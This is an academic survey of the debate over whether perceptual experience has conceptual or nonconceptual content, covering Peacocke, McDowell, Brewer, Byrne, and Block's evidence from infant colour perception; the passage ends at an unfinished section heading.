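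A viewer with better depth vision would have a smaller set, because her experience would be more specific, and it could therefore be wrong in more ways. If she could judge distance to within two centimetres and the wall looked two metres away, a wall at 1.96 metres would make her experience inaccurate.

The sharp limits are a simplification. A wall at 2.09 metres and one at 2.11 metres may look alike to the first viewer, yet the definition makes her experience accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. Similar cases, like the chip red28, caused trouble for demonstrative concepts, but the problem is less serious here because we can let accuracy come in degrees without saying that two different shades are the same.

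### Distances without units, content without concepts

The viewer in the example may have no idea how many metres away the wall is. She sees it at a definite distance, but not in metres or any other unit. Peacocke made this point in the 1980s against the view that propositions can capture all the content of perception. If her experience had the content of the sentence "the wall is two metres away", we would have to say why the unit was metres and not feet, and there would be no reason for either.

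Scenario content avoids the problem. We could restate the example in feet, with limits of roughly 6.2 and 6.9 instead of 1.9 and 2.1, and this would pick out the same set of fillings. The content is the set, and the units belong only to our description of it. The same goes for the concepts in the description. A philosopher can use the concepts of saturation and angle to specify what a child sees even if the child has neither, just as a biologist can give a bird's course in degrees without implying that the bird knows what a degree is.

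A conceptualist can reply that demonstratives have no units either, since the viewer can think "that far". McDowell had compared demonstratives that last only as long as the experience to Wittgenstein's man with his hand on his head. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, answers that the man does not learn his height in any unit this way, and might not even be able to say which mark on the opposite wall is level with the top of his head. Someone who *sees* a height is in a better position, because the height itself is present in her experience and her thought "that tall" refers to it. Like Heck's priority objection, this answer makes the demonstrative depend on the experience, and Brewer's reply to Heck would apply here too. Peacocke later defended the underlying view of magnitudes in *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), which argues that distances, weights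 and other magnitudes are real features of things and explain what happens whether or not anyone measures them.

Peacocke also says that perceptual content has an "analogue" character. Bermúdez explains in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* that this means any value of hue, shape, size or direction can enter the content of an experience, including values for which the perceiver has no concept. The claim is about which contents an experience can have, not about whether the vehicle that carries them is analog, in the sense that some quantity in it varies with the quantity represented.

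So far, scenario content looks a lot like the sets of possible worlds that Stalnaker uses for belief. Peacocke distinguishes perception from belief through his account of belief, whose content he thinks is made up of concepts. On his view, two concepts are distinct if a rational person could accept a thought containing one while not accepting the same thought with the other in its place. For example, someone could judge that a floor plan is square without judging that it is a regular diamond, so the two thoughts contain different concepts, although the shape is the same. A scenario is not made up of concepts. The content view can therefore state how the two kinds of content differ, provided that we accept Peacocke's account of belief.

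In *Nonconceptual Epicycles*, Sedivy (2006) is suspicious of this sort of proviso. She argues that if we keep the background commitments that make nonconceptual content seem inevitable, it is not really an open question whether perceivers need "matching concepts", in Tye's phrase, for the features they perceive. The same point applies to some extent to scenarios. If we specify what someone sees by a set of fillings, it follows that she needs no concepts to see it. The definition shows that nonconceptual content is coherent and that we can state it precisely, but we still need an argument that a set of fillings is the right way to describe how things look to her.

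### The square and the diamond

Peacocke himself thought that scenarios leave something out. His example, which comes from Ernst Mach, is a square standing on one corner. We can see it as a diamond or, with a little effort, as a square that someone has tipped over. These are different experiences, but every part of the surface is in the same place in both, so the scenario is the same. (If someone actually turned the square, the filling would change, and there would be no puzzle.)

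A square has four lines of symmetry. Two of them join the midpoints of opposite sides, and the other two join opposite corners. Peacocke suggests that when we see the figure as a square we see it as symmetrical about the first two lines, and when we see it as a diamond we see it as symmetrical about the other two. He therefore adds a second layer of content, which he calls protopropositional. It consists of objects, properties and relations, where a proposition as he understands it would have concepts. We can write the two contents as pairs:

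$$\langle \text{figure},\ \text{symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides} \rangle$$

$$\langle \text{figure},\ \text{symmetrical about the bisectors of its angles} \rangle$$

The viewer doesn't need the concept of symmetry, or of a bisector, to see the figure in either way.

The two pairs are different contents, because an oblong has the first symmetry without the second and a diamond with unequal angles has the second without the first. But a square has both, so both experiences are accurate. The scenario already settles that the figure is a square, so adding either pair rules out no further fillings. If the scenario is accurate, the figure must have certain features, and the second layer specifies which of these the viewer sees.

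The waterfall illusion seems to show the same limitation. Even if we add movement to the list of features, no filling contains a rock that both drifts and stays still, so the set of fillings that would make the experience accurate is empty. The set would also be empty for an experience of one of Escher's impossible buildings, so it can't distinguish the two experiences. Here too we seem to need content about features as well as whole arrangements.

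The second layer matters for Peacocke's theory of concepts. He explains having a concept like *square* partly by saying which experiences make someone willing to apply it, and this would be circular if those experiences required the concept. He therefore needs different nonconceptual contents for *square* and *regular diamond*, but the scenario alone supplies only one for both.

By 2001 Peacocke put this more generally, holding that an experience represents properties and also the *ways* in which the perceiver perceives them, and that one property can be perceived in several ways. In his example, middle C and the F sharp above it, played together on a piano, can sound like an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth. In the first case we hear the upper note as the seventh of a scale, and in the second as the fourth of a different scale. Listeners can hear the difference without knowing any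 of these terms.

Tye thinks we don't need ways. On his view, the content of an experience consists of the properties that things appear to have. Philosophers call such contents Russellian, after Bertrand Russell, who thought propositions contain things and properties themselves. Tye also thinks that what it is like to have an experience depends entirely on what it represents, so if two experiences of the same figure feel different, they must represent different properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that someone who sees the figure as a square sees it as tilted, and someone who sees it as a diamond sees it as upright.

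Tye's account is simpler, and it works quite well for Mach's figure. The figure is both a tilted square and an upright diamond, so both experiences come out accurate, as they should. But the figure counts as tilted only if we take the bisectors of its sides as the axis, and as upright only if we take the bisectors of its angles. So Tye seems to rely on the same difference as Peacocke did in 1992, when Peacocke's second layer also consisted of properties and relations. The two accounts differ little on this case. Tye is really arguing against the later claim that ways of perceiving are something more than the properties perceived.

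The piano example is harder for Tye to explain. He could say that in one case the upper note sounds as if it leads up to G, and in the other as if it leads down to F. But a pair of notes played alone isn't in any key, so it's not obvious that either property belongs to the sound, or that a listener who hears it the first way is wrong.

Tye also needs to claim that a person can see the figure as tilted without having the concept of being tilted. His contents contain properties and not concepts, but that alone doesn't make them nonconceptual. Bermúdez notes that someone could accept Russellian contents and still hold that a person can't have one without the concepts of its properties.

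Peacocke identifies concepts with what Gottlob Frege called senses, the ways in which thoughts present things. If ways of perceiving are also senses, perceptual content may be conceptual. Peacocke argues that they are not senses. Suppose that hot air bends the light from a distant aircraft, so that we see the aircraft in a direction where it isn't. A sense refers to whatever fits it, but the aircraft doesn't fit the way in which we see it. We still see the aircraft, rather than something else, because it causes our experience.

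García-Carpintero (2006), in *Nonconceptual Modes of Presentation*, agrees that perception has nonconceptual content but thinks that this argument relies on too simple an idea of a way of perceiving. Had the aircraft been a little further to the left, it would have looked a little further to the left, and the same is true of its shape and colour. If the way of perceiving includes this pattern of dependence, the aircraft may fit it despite the illusion. He suspects that Peacocke, who took perceptual contents to be as finely divided as the contents of judgments, thought he needed the argument to show that they are still nonconceptual, and he thinks Peacocke was wrong about this.

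Whoever is right, the example shows that the set of fillings in a scenario doesn't determine which thing we see. The experience is inaccurate because there is no such surface in that direction, but it is still an experience of the aircraft. If another aircraft were exactly where this one seems to be, the scenario would be accurate, although we would not be seeing the second aircraft.

### Perception in a creature with no concepts

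The viewer can have scenario content without the concept of saturation, or any other concept we use to specify the content, but it doesn't follow that she could have it with no concepts at all. Peacocke called the claim that a creature could have scenario content without any concepts the autonomy thesis, and in 1992 he rejected it.

Peacocke's argument concerns what makes content spatial. Suppose an animal always turns away when light falls on its left side. A reflex could explain this without the animal representing anything as being on its left. Peacocke thought that to represent places, a creature must at least be able to use its experiences to build a single picture of its surroundings, keep that picture up to date and recognise a place when it returns. To do this, it must keep track of its own changing position as well as the positions of other things. He concluded that a creature with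 scenario content must have at least a rudimentary first-person concept, even if it has few other concepts.

Bermúdez replied in 1994 that the last step doesn't follow, because a creature can keep track of its own position without *thinking* of itself. When we walk forwards, for example, the things we see seem to spread outwards from the point we are heading for, and this carries information about our movement. Similarly, the perceiver's body fixes a scenario's origin but needn't be one of the things the scenario represents, just as a photograph can show where the camera was without showing the camera.

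The dispute affects what nonconceptual content can explain. Bermúdez distinguishes two projects. One explains what it is to have a concept such as *red* by describing how its possessor responds to experiences of red things. This requires only that she could have the experiences without the concept *red*, so someone who rejects the autonomy thesis can still pursue it. The other project explains how an infant with no concepts acquires some. If the infant can't represent anything until she has concepts, she can't start with nonconceptual content. Rejecting the thesis is even harder for those who think, as Bermúdez and Macpherson do, that concepts require language, because they would have to say that no animal without language perceives anything as being anywhere.

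Peacocke was not convinced at first, but by 2002 he had accepted the autonomy thesis for much the same reason Bermúdez had given. He agreed that a creature can meet his conditions on spatial content without a first-person concept. He seems to have been right to change his mind, since the conditions concern what a creature can do with its experiences and do not obviously require it to have thoughts about itself.

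Peacocke kept part of his earlier view, however. In the 2001 paper he argues that a creature without concepts can have experiences whose accuracy depends on an objective world, but that it doesn't think of the world as objective. Such a creature might be able to tell whether three trees are in a straight line only by looking at them or by consulting its mental map of the area. A child who picks up a ruler to check whether three things are in line treats being in a straight line as a relation that she could find out about in other ways, including ways she hasn't thought of yet. Peacocke takes this openness to be part of having the concept of a straight line. Similarly, a creature that knows about itself only through perception, memory and its map can't entertain the idea that it rolled over four times while it was asleep.

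This distinction lets Peacocke say that people and animals share some perceptual content while agreeing with McDowell that concepts make a large difference. It also makes the autonomy thesis more modest than it sounds, because the thesis is only that a creature without concepts *could* have experiences with scenario content. Whether cats or human infants actually have such experiences is partly a question for experiment.

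### Reasons and the view from outside

Arnon Cahen (2019) objects that the account is too external to explain how experience gives us reasons. Peacocke specifies the content of an experience by the ways the space outside the perceiver could be filled. Many philosophers who think that experiences justify beliefs also think that a person's reasons must be available to her from her own point of view. A set of fillings, described in terms of angles and saturation, doesn't seem to be. We can use it to specify when her experience is accurate, but we also need to explain what makes it reasonable, from her point of view, to believe that there is a wall in front of her.

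Mach's figure strengthens the objection. Someone who sees the figure as a diamond has a good reason to judge that it is a diamond, but she may have no reason to judge that it is a square, at least until she looks at it differently or works it out. The scenario is the same whichever way she sees the figure, so it can't by itself explain why she has one reason and not the other. The second layer does better, because it changes with how she sees the figure. But it consists of the figure and its symmetries, which are also out in the world, and she may never have thought about symmetry.

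Peacocke replies that the ways we perceive things are conscious and that we can think about them. Someone who has no concept of symmetry can still give her reason by saying "it's a diamond because it looks that way", where "that way" refers to the way she sees it. Her thought is conceptual, but the way of seeing that it refers to doesn't have to be. This isn't enough for McDowell, because he thinks an experience can give her a reason only if its content is already conceptual.

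## McDowell's case that experience is conceptual

McDowell does not claim that experience seems conceptual to the person having it. As Kelly points out in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, philosophers who start from how experience seems usually conclude that it is richer than thought. McDowell and Brewer start from a worry about how experience can give us reasons for our beliefs. *Mind and World* contains the best-known argument from this worry, which runs as follows:

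1. Beliefs about the world must answer to experience. That is, our experiences must be able to give us reasons to hold these beliefs or to give them up.
2. Only something that stands in rational relations to a belief, for example by implying it or making it more likely, can be a reason for it.
3. Rational relations hold only among things with conceptual content.
4. So experiences have conceptual content.

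McDowell states the conclusion in Kant's terms. Receptivity is our capacity to take things in through the senses, and spontaneity is our capacity to think with concepts. McDowell, quoted in Byrne's *Perception and conceptual content* (2013), says that experiences have rational relations to beliefs only if "spontaneity is already implicated in receptivity". If he is right, the ordinary claim that experiences justify beliefs leads to the controversial claim that experience has conceptual content.

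Suppose a woman looks at a floor tile and judges, "That is square." Seeing the tile seems to give her a good reason for her judgment. The dispute is about what her experience must be like for it to be her reason.

### The Myth of the Given

One traditional answer is that the tile gives her a sensation, such as that of a white patch with four corners. She would have this sensation even if she had no concepts, and it supports her judgment just by occurring. Wilfrid Sellars attacked this answer in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) and named it the Myth of the Given. He pointed out that its defenders believed three things that cannot all be true: that anyone who has a sensation of red thereby knows that something is red, that we don't have to learn to have sensations, and that we do have to learn to recognise things as red. If the first two were true, newborn babies would know that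 things were red, which the third rules out. Sellars rejected the first. So on his view, a sensation might cause the woman to believe that the tile is square, but having it is not a way of knowing anything about the tile.

Sellars held that when we call someone's state knowledge, we place it in the "logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say. McDowell explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* that a person who knows that something is so can state it with a certain sort of entitlement. He adds that Sellars applied the image to more than knowledge, and McDowell does too. He thinks that the woman's beliefs could not even be *about* the tile unless her experiences could give her reasons for them. A sensation that merely caused a belief would at best excuse her for having it, just as someone dropped by a tornado in a place she is forbidden to enter can't be blamed for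 being there, even though the tornado gave her no reason to go.

Donald Davidson concluded instead that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". On his coherentist view, seeing the tile causes the woman to believe that it is square, but the belief is justified by how well it fits with her other beliefs, for example that the tiles in this box are square and that her eyesight is good. McDowell objects that if beliefs get support only from one another, nothing outside them gives us any reason to believe one thing rather than another. Davidson's answer was that most of a person's beliefs must be true, because an interpreter can work out what they are about only by looking at what causes them. McDowell thinks this answer takes for granted that the person has states that are about the world, and he doubts that she could have them if experience gave her no reasons.

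Wright (1996), in *Human Nature?*, uses McDowell's image of a seesaw between two hopeless views to describe the problem. The space of reasons lies inside a larger realm of natural law. Believers in the Given want something from the outer realm to count as a reason. Coherentists accept that the outer realm can affect the space of reasons only causally. McDowell avoids both views by denying that experience lies outside the space of reasons.

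McDowell also treats nonconceptual content as a version of the Given. Evans thought that we make judgments on the basis of experiences whose content is nonconceptual, and McDowell replies that such experiences could at most excuse the judgments. But Davidson's objection to sensations doesn't apply to these experiences. He objected that sensations aren't attitudes towards anything that could be true, so no belief can follow from them, whereas experiences with nonconceptual content can be accurate or inaccurate. McDowell therefore needs a separate argument against them, which step 3 is supposed to supply.

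### Seeing without judging

In *Mind and World*, the woman's experience and her judgment have the same content, *that this is square*, but seeing the tile as square doesn't require judging that it is. McDowell illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows about the illusion still sees the lines as unequal but doesn't judge that they are. Judging is something she does and can take responsibility for, whereas seeing happens to her. McDowell holds that seeing and judging use the same conceptual capacities, but that she doesn't choose how to use them in seeing.

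So when the woman judges that the tile is square, she accepts what her experience already represents. If the experience isn't misleading, what it represents is a fact, so the world itself constrains what she believes. McDowell says this constraint comes from outside her thinking, but not from outside what she can think.

For McDowell, the capacities at work in seeing count as conceptual only because a perceiver can also use them actively. She can infer that a square tile will fit a square gap, wonder whether the light is deceiving her, and change her mind. He requires demonstrative concepts to last for a while after the experience for the same reason. His notion of a concept is therefore close to the most demanding kind, which makes it hard for him to account for animals and infants.

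### Support from accuracy alone

Heck opens with an example that makes step 3 look natural. I know that my cup is yellow because I see that it is yellow, and the obvious account is that seeing, like believing, relates me to the proposition that the cup is yellow. Conceptualists can then say that experience supports belief in the way one belief supports another.

But one content can support another whenever the accuracy of the first makes the truth of the second certain or likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heck's earlier paper defends nonconceptual content in roughly this way. Peacocke's scenarios show how it could work. Suppose that the woman can see that two sides of a tile differ in length once the difference is more than half a centimetre, and that people call a floor tile square as long as the difference is less than one centimetre. (The angles would need similar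 treatment.) Let $S_e$ be the scenario content of her experience, and let $T$ be the set of fillings in which the tile counts as square. Then

$$S_e \subseteq T$$

Every filling that would make her experience accurate would also make her judgment true. Her experience therefore entails her judgment, as the premises of a valid argument entail its conclusion, and she needs no concepts to have such an experience. If she were a cabinetmaker who called things square only when their sides matched to the millimetre, some fillings in $S_e$ would fall outside $T$. Her experience would then make her judgment more likely to be true without guaranteeing it.

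This refutes step 3 if "rational relations" means relations between contents. McDowell can reply that a relation between contents doesn't give anybody a reason. Seventy rings may guarantee that a tree is seventy years old, but the tree has no reason to believe anything. Heck can answer that experiences, unlike tree rings, are conscious states in which things *seem to someone* to be a certain way. When the tile looks square to the woman, she doesn't merely entertain the idea of a square tile, as she might in imagining one.

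Mach's figure is still a problem for this account, because a scenario that guarantees the truth of "that is square" also guarantees the truth of "that is a regular diamond", regardless of which one the person has a reason to judge.

### Building the reason into the concept

Peacocke solves this problem by appealing to how the woman sees the tile. On his theory, part of having the concept *square* is being willing to apply it to a right-angled figure when one sees the symmetry about the bisectors of its sides. If she sees the tile this way and has no reason to distrust her eyes, her judgment is rational.

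Not every rule that we could build into a concept is a good one. Arthur Prior made this point by inventing a word, "tonk", with two rules. From any statement A we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" we may infer B. Anyone who followed these rules could prove anything. To avoid making the reason good merely by definition, Peacocke requires an explanation of why the step from the experience to the judgment leads to truth, just as logicians explain why a rule of inference never leads from truths to falsehoods. For *square*, the explanation is that anything that really has the shape it appears to have, when we see it in the relevant way, must be square. The woman needn't know this explanation, any more than people who reason validly need to know logic.

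Peacocke also restates the argument from learning in terms of reasons. When someone learns the concept *pyramid* by looking at one, her experience must already give her a good enough reason to apply the concept. Otherwise it wouldn't be a concept we can apply just by looking. Conceptualists can answer, as they do about colours, that she gains the concept and the experience together.

McDowell defends step 3 by placing two demands on rational thinkers. A rational thinker must be able to examine whether one thing is a reason for another, and to state her reasons for acting and judging. He doubts that she could do either if the content of her experience were nonconceptual. Peacocke accepts the first demand and is unsure about the second, but he thinks the woman can meet both by using the phrase "it looks that way", which on his account refers to a nonconceptual way of seeing.

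In 1998 McDowell replied that "that way" doesn't refer to anything in such a sentence. He thinks it works like "square" in "it looks square", so anyone who uses it is expressing the content of her experience with a concept. This may be the better account of the English phrase. But Peacocke needs only the claim that people can think about how things look to them, and it is hard to see why McDowell would deny that.

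### Brewer's demand and reasons that are not premises

Brewer puts the emphasis on the person. In *Perception and Reason* he argues that an experience can be her reason only if she recognises it as a reason. If the content of the experience consists of concepts she has, she understands it simply by having the experience, and so she grasps how it bears on what she might judge. If the content is nonconceptual, having the experience isn't enough for understanding. Brewer thinks she would then have to reason about her own state of mind:

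1. This experience is of kind F.
2. Any experience of kind F is a reason to believe that the tile is square.
3. So I have a reason to believe that the tile is square.

Nobody reasons like this when looking at a tile, and any adequate description of kind F would be, in Brewer's words, "hideously complex".

Peacocke agrees that nonconceptualists would be in trouble if they needed this reasoning, but he thinks they can do without it. The woman's experience represents the tile in front of her as having a certain shape, which she sees in a certain way, and from this she judges that the tile is square. Both contents are about the tile, not her mind. To check this step, she can ask whether something that looked that way would be square, and answer with the same ability she uses to judge shapes. Brewer later objected that accounts like this explain how she appreciates her reason only by falling back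 on a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are supported by something that needs no support itself.

The disagreement seems to be about when the recognition has to happen. Brewer thinks it must come with the experience, while Peacocke treats it as a further ability that a reflective person can exercise when she wants to. Most people who judge that a tile is square never exercise this ability, and we don't usually conclude that they have no reason for their judgment. Chuard, in *Perceptual reasons*, finds Brewer's premises poorly motivated and suggests that opponents could accept them without accepting his conclusion. Brewer himself later rejected the idea that experience has representational content, in *Perception and Content*, because he thinks perception presents us directly with physical things. If he is right, the woman's reason comes from the tile and not from any content,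 conceptual or otherwise.

Other nonconceptualists deny that a reason has to work like a premise. Peacocke accepts that an inference needs conceptual content in both its premises and its conclusion, but he doesn't think the woman infers anything when she looks at a tile and judges it to be square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Raleigh with the claim that justification need not be inferential. It also cites Alan Millar's 1991 account of how experiences can justify beliefs even though concepts play no part in determining the contents of those experiences. On such views, the look of the tile directly justifies the judgment "that is square".

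Pain is a good test case because someone in pain has an excellent reason to judge that she is, but a pain arguably doesn't represent anything. McDowell replies in *Mind and World* that a person's awareness of her own pain is also conceptual. His reply is consistent, but unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept his conclusion.

### What McDowell gave up in 2008

In "Avoiding the Myth of the Given", McDowell gave up two of his earlier assumptions. The first was that an experience, like a judgment, has propositional content, meaning that it represents *that* something is so. *McDowell and the Propositionality of Perceptual Content Thesis* connects this assumption with the early Wittgenstein and notes why many people would find it puzzling. When I look around my room, I would ordinarily say that I see things, such as my desk and its colour. The second assumption was that the content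 of an experience includes everything the experience enables us to know without inference.

In McDowell's example, someone who knows about birds sees a cardinal and knows, without working it out, that it is a cardinal. A companion who has never heard of cardinals might see the bird in exactly the same way. In 1994 McDowell would have said that the first person's experience included the concept *cardinal*. In 2008 he says that the experience only makes the bird visible to her, and that she then uses her ability to recognise cardinals.

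McDowell calls what remains in the experience intuitional content, after Kant's word for the way the senses present us with particular things. In vision it includes features such as colour, shape, size, position and movement. These come to us together, as features of one thing, not yet divided into separate claims. So the woman's experience presents her with the tile, including its shape, but no longer has the content *that this is square*. When she judges "that is square", she picks out one aspect of what she sees and puts it into words. If she had no concept for the shape, she could form one by giving it a name.

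McDowell still calls this content conceptual because he thinks that the capacities that hold a judgment together also hold the experience together, and that every aspect of the experience is already in a form that the perceiver could make into the content of a concept.

McDowell concedes a lot in this revision. By the usual definition, some intuitional content is now nonconceptual, because a perceiver may not yet have a concept for every aspect of what she sees. She no longer has to think of an unfamiliar shade as "coloured thus" in order to see it. It is enough that she could go on to do so, and a nonconceptualist can agree that people can form concepts of whatever they see. The two sides still disagree over McDowell's claim about what holds an experience together, and the argument about reasons doesn't obviously support that claim.

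The change also weakens McDowell's argument. In 1994 he could easily explain how an experience could be a reason, because the woman accepted in judgment exactly what her experience represented. Now her experience contains no proposition for her to accept. McDowell still thinks that seeing the tile entitles her to judge that it is square, so he must allow that an experience can rationally support a judgment even though its content could not be a premise for it. This makes it harder for him to insist, against Peacocke, that only conceptual content can provide such support. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues against both of his retractions and prefers the earlier view. That view explains the woman's reason more simply, but it has to say that whenever she sees anything, she sees *that* something is the case.

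### Byrne's route through belief

Byrne also concludes that perception involves concepts, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on reasoning like McDowell's. But in his 2020 chapter he argues from belief rather than the demand for reasons. Perception is useful to animals because it gives them knowledge of their surroundings, and knowledge includes belief. Simple animals never question what their senses present to them, so evolution had no need to give them a separate stage of accepting it. The simplest hypothesis is that their perceiving already includes believing. Since evolution works by small changes, human perceiving probably does too.

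Byrne therefore has to treat the Müller-Lyer figure differently from McDowell. He suggests that someone who knows about the illusion has two conflicting beliefs about the lines and stops the false one from guiding what she does. He compares the false belief to a delusion, which can stay cut off from a person's other beliefs and persist despite any amount of evidence against it. This is possible, but it's an uncomfortable claim about someone who has just measured the lines and has no doubt that they are equal. Byrne admits that his case is not decisive.

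If Byrne is right, the woman who sees the tile as square already believes that it is square, so there is no step from experience to belief to justify. She needn't have evidence for the belief either. Byrne thinks some perceptual knowledge rests on no evidence, as when a person knows by sight that a dark spot is moving. This undermines McDowell's first step, at least if answering to experience means having experiences as reasons.

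Byrne's conclusion also supports McDowell less than it seems to. Bees can learn their way through mazes and tell two objects from three, so Byrne credits them with knowledge, and therefore with beliefs and concepts. Most nonconceptualists use "concept" more strictly and could accept everything he says about bees. McDowell could not, because he thinks that to believe something is to exercise the freedom to judge for oneself and to answer criticism. Byrne grants that beliefs are open to criticism but denies that a believer must be able to reply to it, or even to speak.

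### Animals and infants

On McDowell's demanding notion of a concept, dogs and babies have none, so his claim that all perceptual experience is conceptual seems to imply that they don't perceive. He denies this and calls it a "plain fact" that we share perception with other animals. In his view, a dog is sensitive to features of its environment that matter to it, such as food and danger, and there is something that the environment is *for the dog*. He calls this proto-subjectivity, partly to distance himself from Descartes's view that animals are automata. But he thinks a dog has no experience of an objective world, because that requires the ability to think about itself and its experiences. Human infants start out in the same condition and grow into the space of reasons through their upbringing, above all by learning a language.

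So McDowell thinks that reason changes what it is to perceive, rather than being added to perceptual experiences that people share with dogs. Hubert Dreyfus has objected that this misdescribes even the skilled activity of adults. Peacocke calls the view the hard line on animal perception. On this view, when a dog and its owner look at the same tiled floor, it can't be literally true that the dog has a visual experience of a surface at a certain distance and direction in exactly the sense that its owner does. Peacocke finds this hard to believe, especially since the two have similar brain structures for vision. He thinks we would need a very good argument to accept it, and that McDowell's argument about reasons isn't good enough.

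McDowell also has to explain what happens when a dog misjudges the height of a step. The dog's perception seems to have represented the step as lower than it was. If so, the dog, which has no concepts, was in a state that could be accurate or inaccurate, and nonconceptual content requires nothing more. McDowell treats talk of content in the mechanisms *inside* a perceiver as merely "as if" talk, but the dog itself misjudged the step. He could accept that dogs have nonconceptual content and restrict his conceptualism to rational perceivers. He would then object only to the idea that nonconceptual content could be anyone's reason for a belief.

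The restriction makes it hard for McDowell to explain how children's experience develops. A baby crawls across the tiles at ten months, and at five years the same child says that they are square. On his account her experiences have changed in kind, though she may have found her way around the furniture in much the same way throughout. This isn't absurd, since people who learn to read come to see a printed page differently, rather than adding a thought to an unchanged experience. But someone who can't read can still copy out the letters, and the natural explanation is that she sees the same shapes as a reader does.

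## What infants and early vision show

Experiments can partly answer whether a baby's perception changes in kind when she acquires concepts, because psychologists can compare what babies see with how they use what they see. Block (2023) makes this comparison for colour in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, and argues that babies between six and eleven months old see colours, and even sort them into groups such as blue and green, without using colour concepts. He also thinks that adults still see colours this way.

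Block counts a representation as a concept only if it has a role in thinking, such as reasoning or deciding. This standard is harder for a baby to meet than telling two colours apart, but much easier than McDowell's. Block therefore needs evidence that babies see and sort colours, and separate evidence that they don't use their representations of colour in thinking.

### How infants sort colours

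Babies tend to look at a disk that differs in colour from its background, so researchers can record their eye movements to find out which colours they can tell apart. Two-month-olds can tell red from green, and three-month-olds can tell blue from yellow. By four to six months, babies can tell colours apart almost as well as adults.

In 2005 Anna Franklin and colleagues showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on an equally bright background. The babies looked sooner at a blue patch on a green background than at a patch on a different shade of its own colour, although patch and background differed by the same amount on a standard measure in both cases. Psychologists call this categorical perception, meaning that differences across the boundary between two categories are easier to detect than equal differences within one. Similarly, we see bands in a rainbow although the wavelength changes smoothly.

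Skelton and colleagues (2017) mapped the colour categories of babies aged four to six months. Each baby saw one colour on both sides of a display until she lost interest, then saw it on one side and a new colour on the other. If she looked longer at the new colour, she was treating it as new. The babies ignored changes within five ranges, which English speakers would call roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Four of the five boundaries fall where boundaries tend to fall in the world's languages. The exception is the boundary between green and blue, since many languages use one word for both colours. The babies didn't know any colour words, so they can't have learned these categories from them.

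### When a red ball turns green

In 1999 Teresa Wilcox published experiments in which an object passed behind a screen barely wide enough to hide it and a different object came out the other side, so that to adults one seemed to change into the other. Babies look longer at events that surprise them. At four and a half months they looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out, and at seven and a half months they also looked longer when a duck turned into a truck. They didn't look longer when a red ball turned green until they were eleven and a half months old. Block concludes that the younger babies see the colours but normally fail to notice the change, because they don't represent colour in a form they can use in thought.

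However, Block admits that this task probably doesn't test thinking, because the object is out of sight so briefly that a short-lived visual trace could last until it reappears. He therefore relies more on tasks that require working memory, the system that holds information ready for use in reasoning. In a study by Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall (2000), twelve-month-olds saw a disk come out from behind a screen and go back, and then a triangle do the same. They had to remember the disk for about four seconds while they watched the triangle. When the screen went up, they looked longer if one of the objects had the wrong shape. In a version where the objects differed only in colour, they did not look longer if one had the wrong colour.

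Jean-Rémy Hochmann found a similar difference in his doctoral research. Twelve-month-olds learned that a toy would appear on a particular side whenever two figures had the same shape, but showed no significant sign of learning the corresponding rule for colour. Block acknowledges that a different method might have revealed the ability.

These babies were twelve months old, slightly older than the ones who noticed the ball turning green. Their difficulty with colour shows that babies' use of colour lags behind their use of shape, but it is weak evidence about babies of six to eleven months. But Raftopoulos and Müller, in *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, also cite the Tremoulet study as showing that twelve-month-olds use colour as well as shape to tell objects apart when position and movement are not enough. Perhaps the babies used colour to work out that there were two objects, but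 did not expect each to keep its colour.

Block also cites experiments on how many objects babies expect to find behind a screen. He says babies use shape and kind to form these expectations long before they use colour. But Raftopoulos and Müller report that in one of these studies, by Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996), ten-month-olds could not use such features to infer hidden objects at all. The babies weren't surprised when a white truck went behind the screen and a yellow duck came out. So the gap between colour and other features seems to vary a good deal with the task.

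### From infants to adults

Block's argument can be set out as follows:

1. From about four months, infants perceive colours and sort them into categories.
2. Between six and eleven months, they do not normally activate colour concepts.
3. If their colour perception were conceptual, they would activate colour concepts whenever they saw colours.
4. So their colour perception is nonconceptual.
5. Adults keep the kind of colour perception they had as infants, although language and knowledge may shift the categories.
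6. So adults' colour perception is nonconceptual too.

Premise 2 is that the concepts are inactive, which is compatible with the infants having them. Block, like Schmidt, thinks what matters is whether a person uses her concepts in perceiving. He also applies the word "nonconceptual" to states, not contents. He thinks a perception and a thought can have the same content, and that they differ mainly in format because perception is iconic. So even if his argument succeeds, it supports only the state view.

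A follower of McDowell could say that infants aren't in the space of reasons and so don't really perceive colours. Block replies that infants get bored with a colour, turn away from it and become interested again when a new one appears. At six months they prefer looking at a normally coloured face to looking at a blue one. This suggests that the baby herself, not just some mechanism inside her, sees the colours. But McDowell could accept all this and say about babies what he says about dogs.

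Premise 5 needs evidence about adults. One case is a man who was an insurance company's expert on car paint until a stroke damaged language areas in his left hemisphere. He could give the usual colours of sixteen out of twenty named objects, but he was very poor at naming the colours he saw. His ability to sort colours into categories was at the low end of normal, and the colours he sorted correctly were not reliably the ones he named correctly. Block takes this to show that perceptual colour categories are distinct from colour concepts.

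The case shows more clearly that they are distinct from colour *names*. The man once worked out that a sample was red by thinking it was the same colour as blood. He had to think about the colour he was looking at to do this, so he seems to have kept some concept of it.

Block also cites a 2021 experiment in which Jasper Hajonides and colleagues showed people coloured patterns and tried to work out the colours they saw from electrical activity on the scalp. The useful signals came mostly from visual areas at the back of the head, between 150 and 350 milliseconds after the patterns appeared, with little or nothing from the front, where Block locates conceptual processing. He cautions that the method is not very sensitive and that the analysis averaged over all the colours.

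Speakers of Greek and Russian provide another test, because both languages have separate words for light and dark blue. One study found that Greek speakers' brains distinguished the two blues within about 130 milliseconds, early enough to suggest that language affects vision. A similar study of Russian speakers found no difference until about 290 milliseconds, by which time concepts could be involved. Block points out that even the early effect would fit his view, because language might adjust a perceptual category without turning it into a concept. This is reasonable, but it means that evidence of language's influence can't settle whether premise 5 is true.

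Firestone and Phillips (2023), reviewing Block's book, add that it may be risky to generalise from infants' colour vision to vision as a whole. Infants do better with shape in several of these experiments, so colour might be a special case.

### Concepts that infants may have but not use

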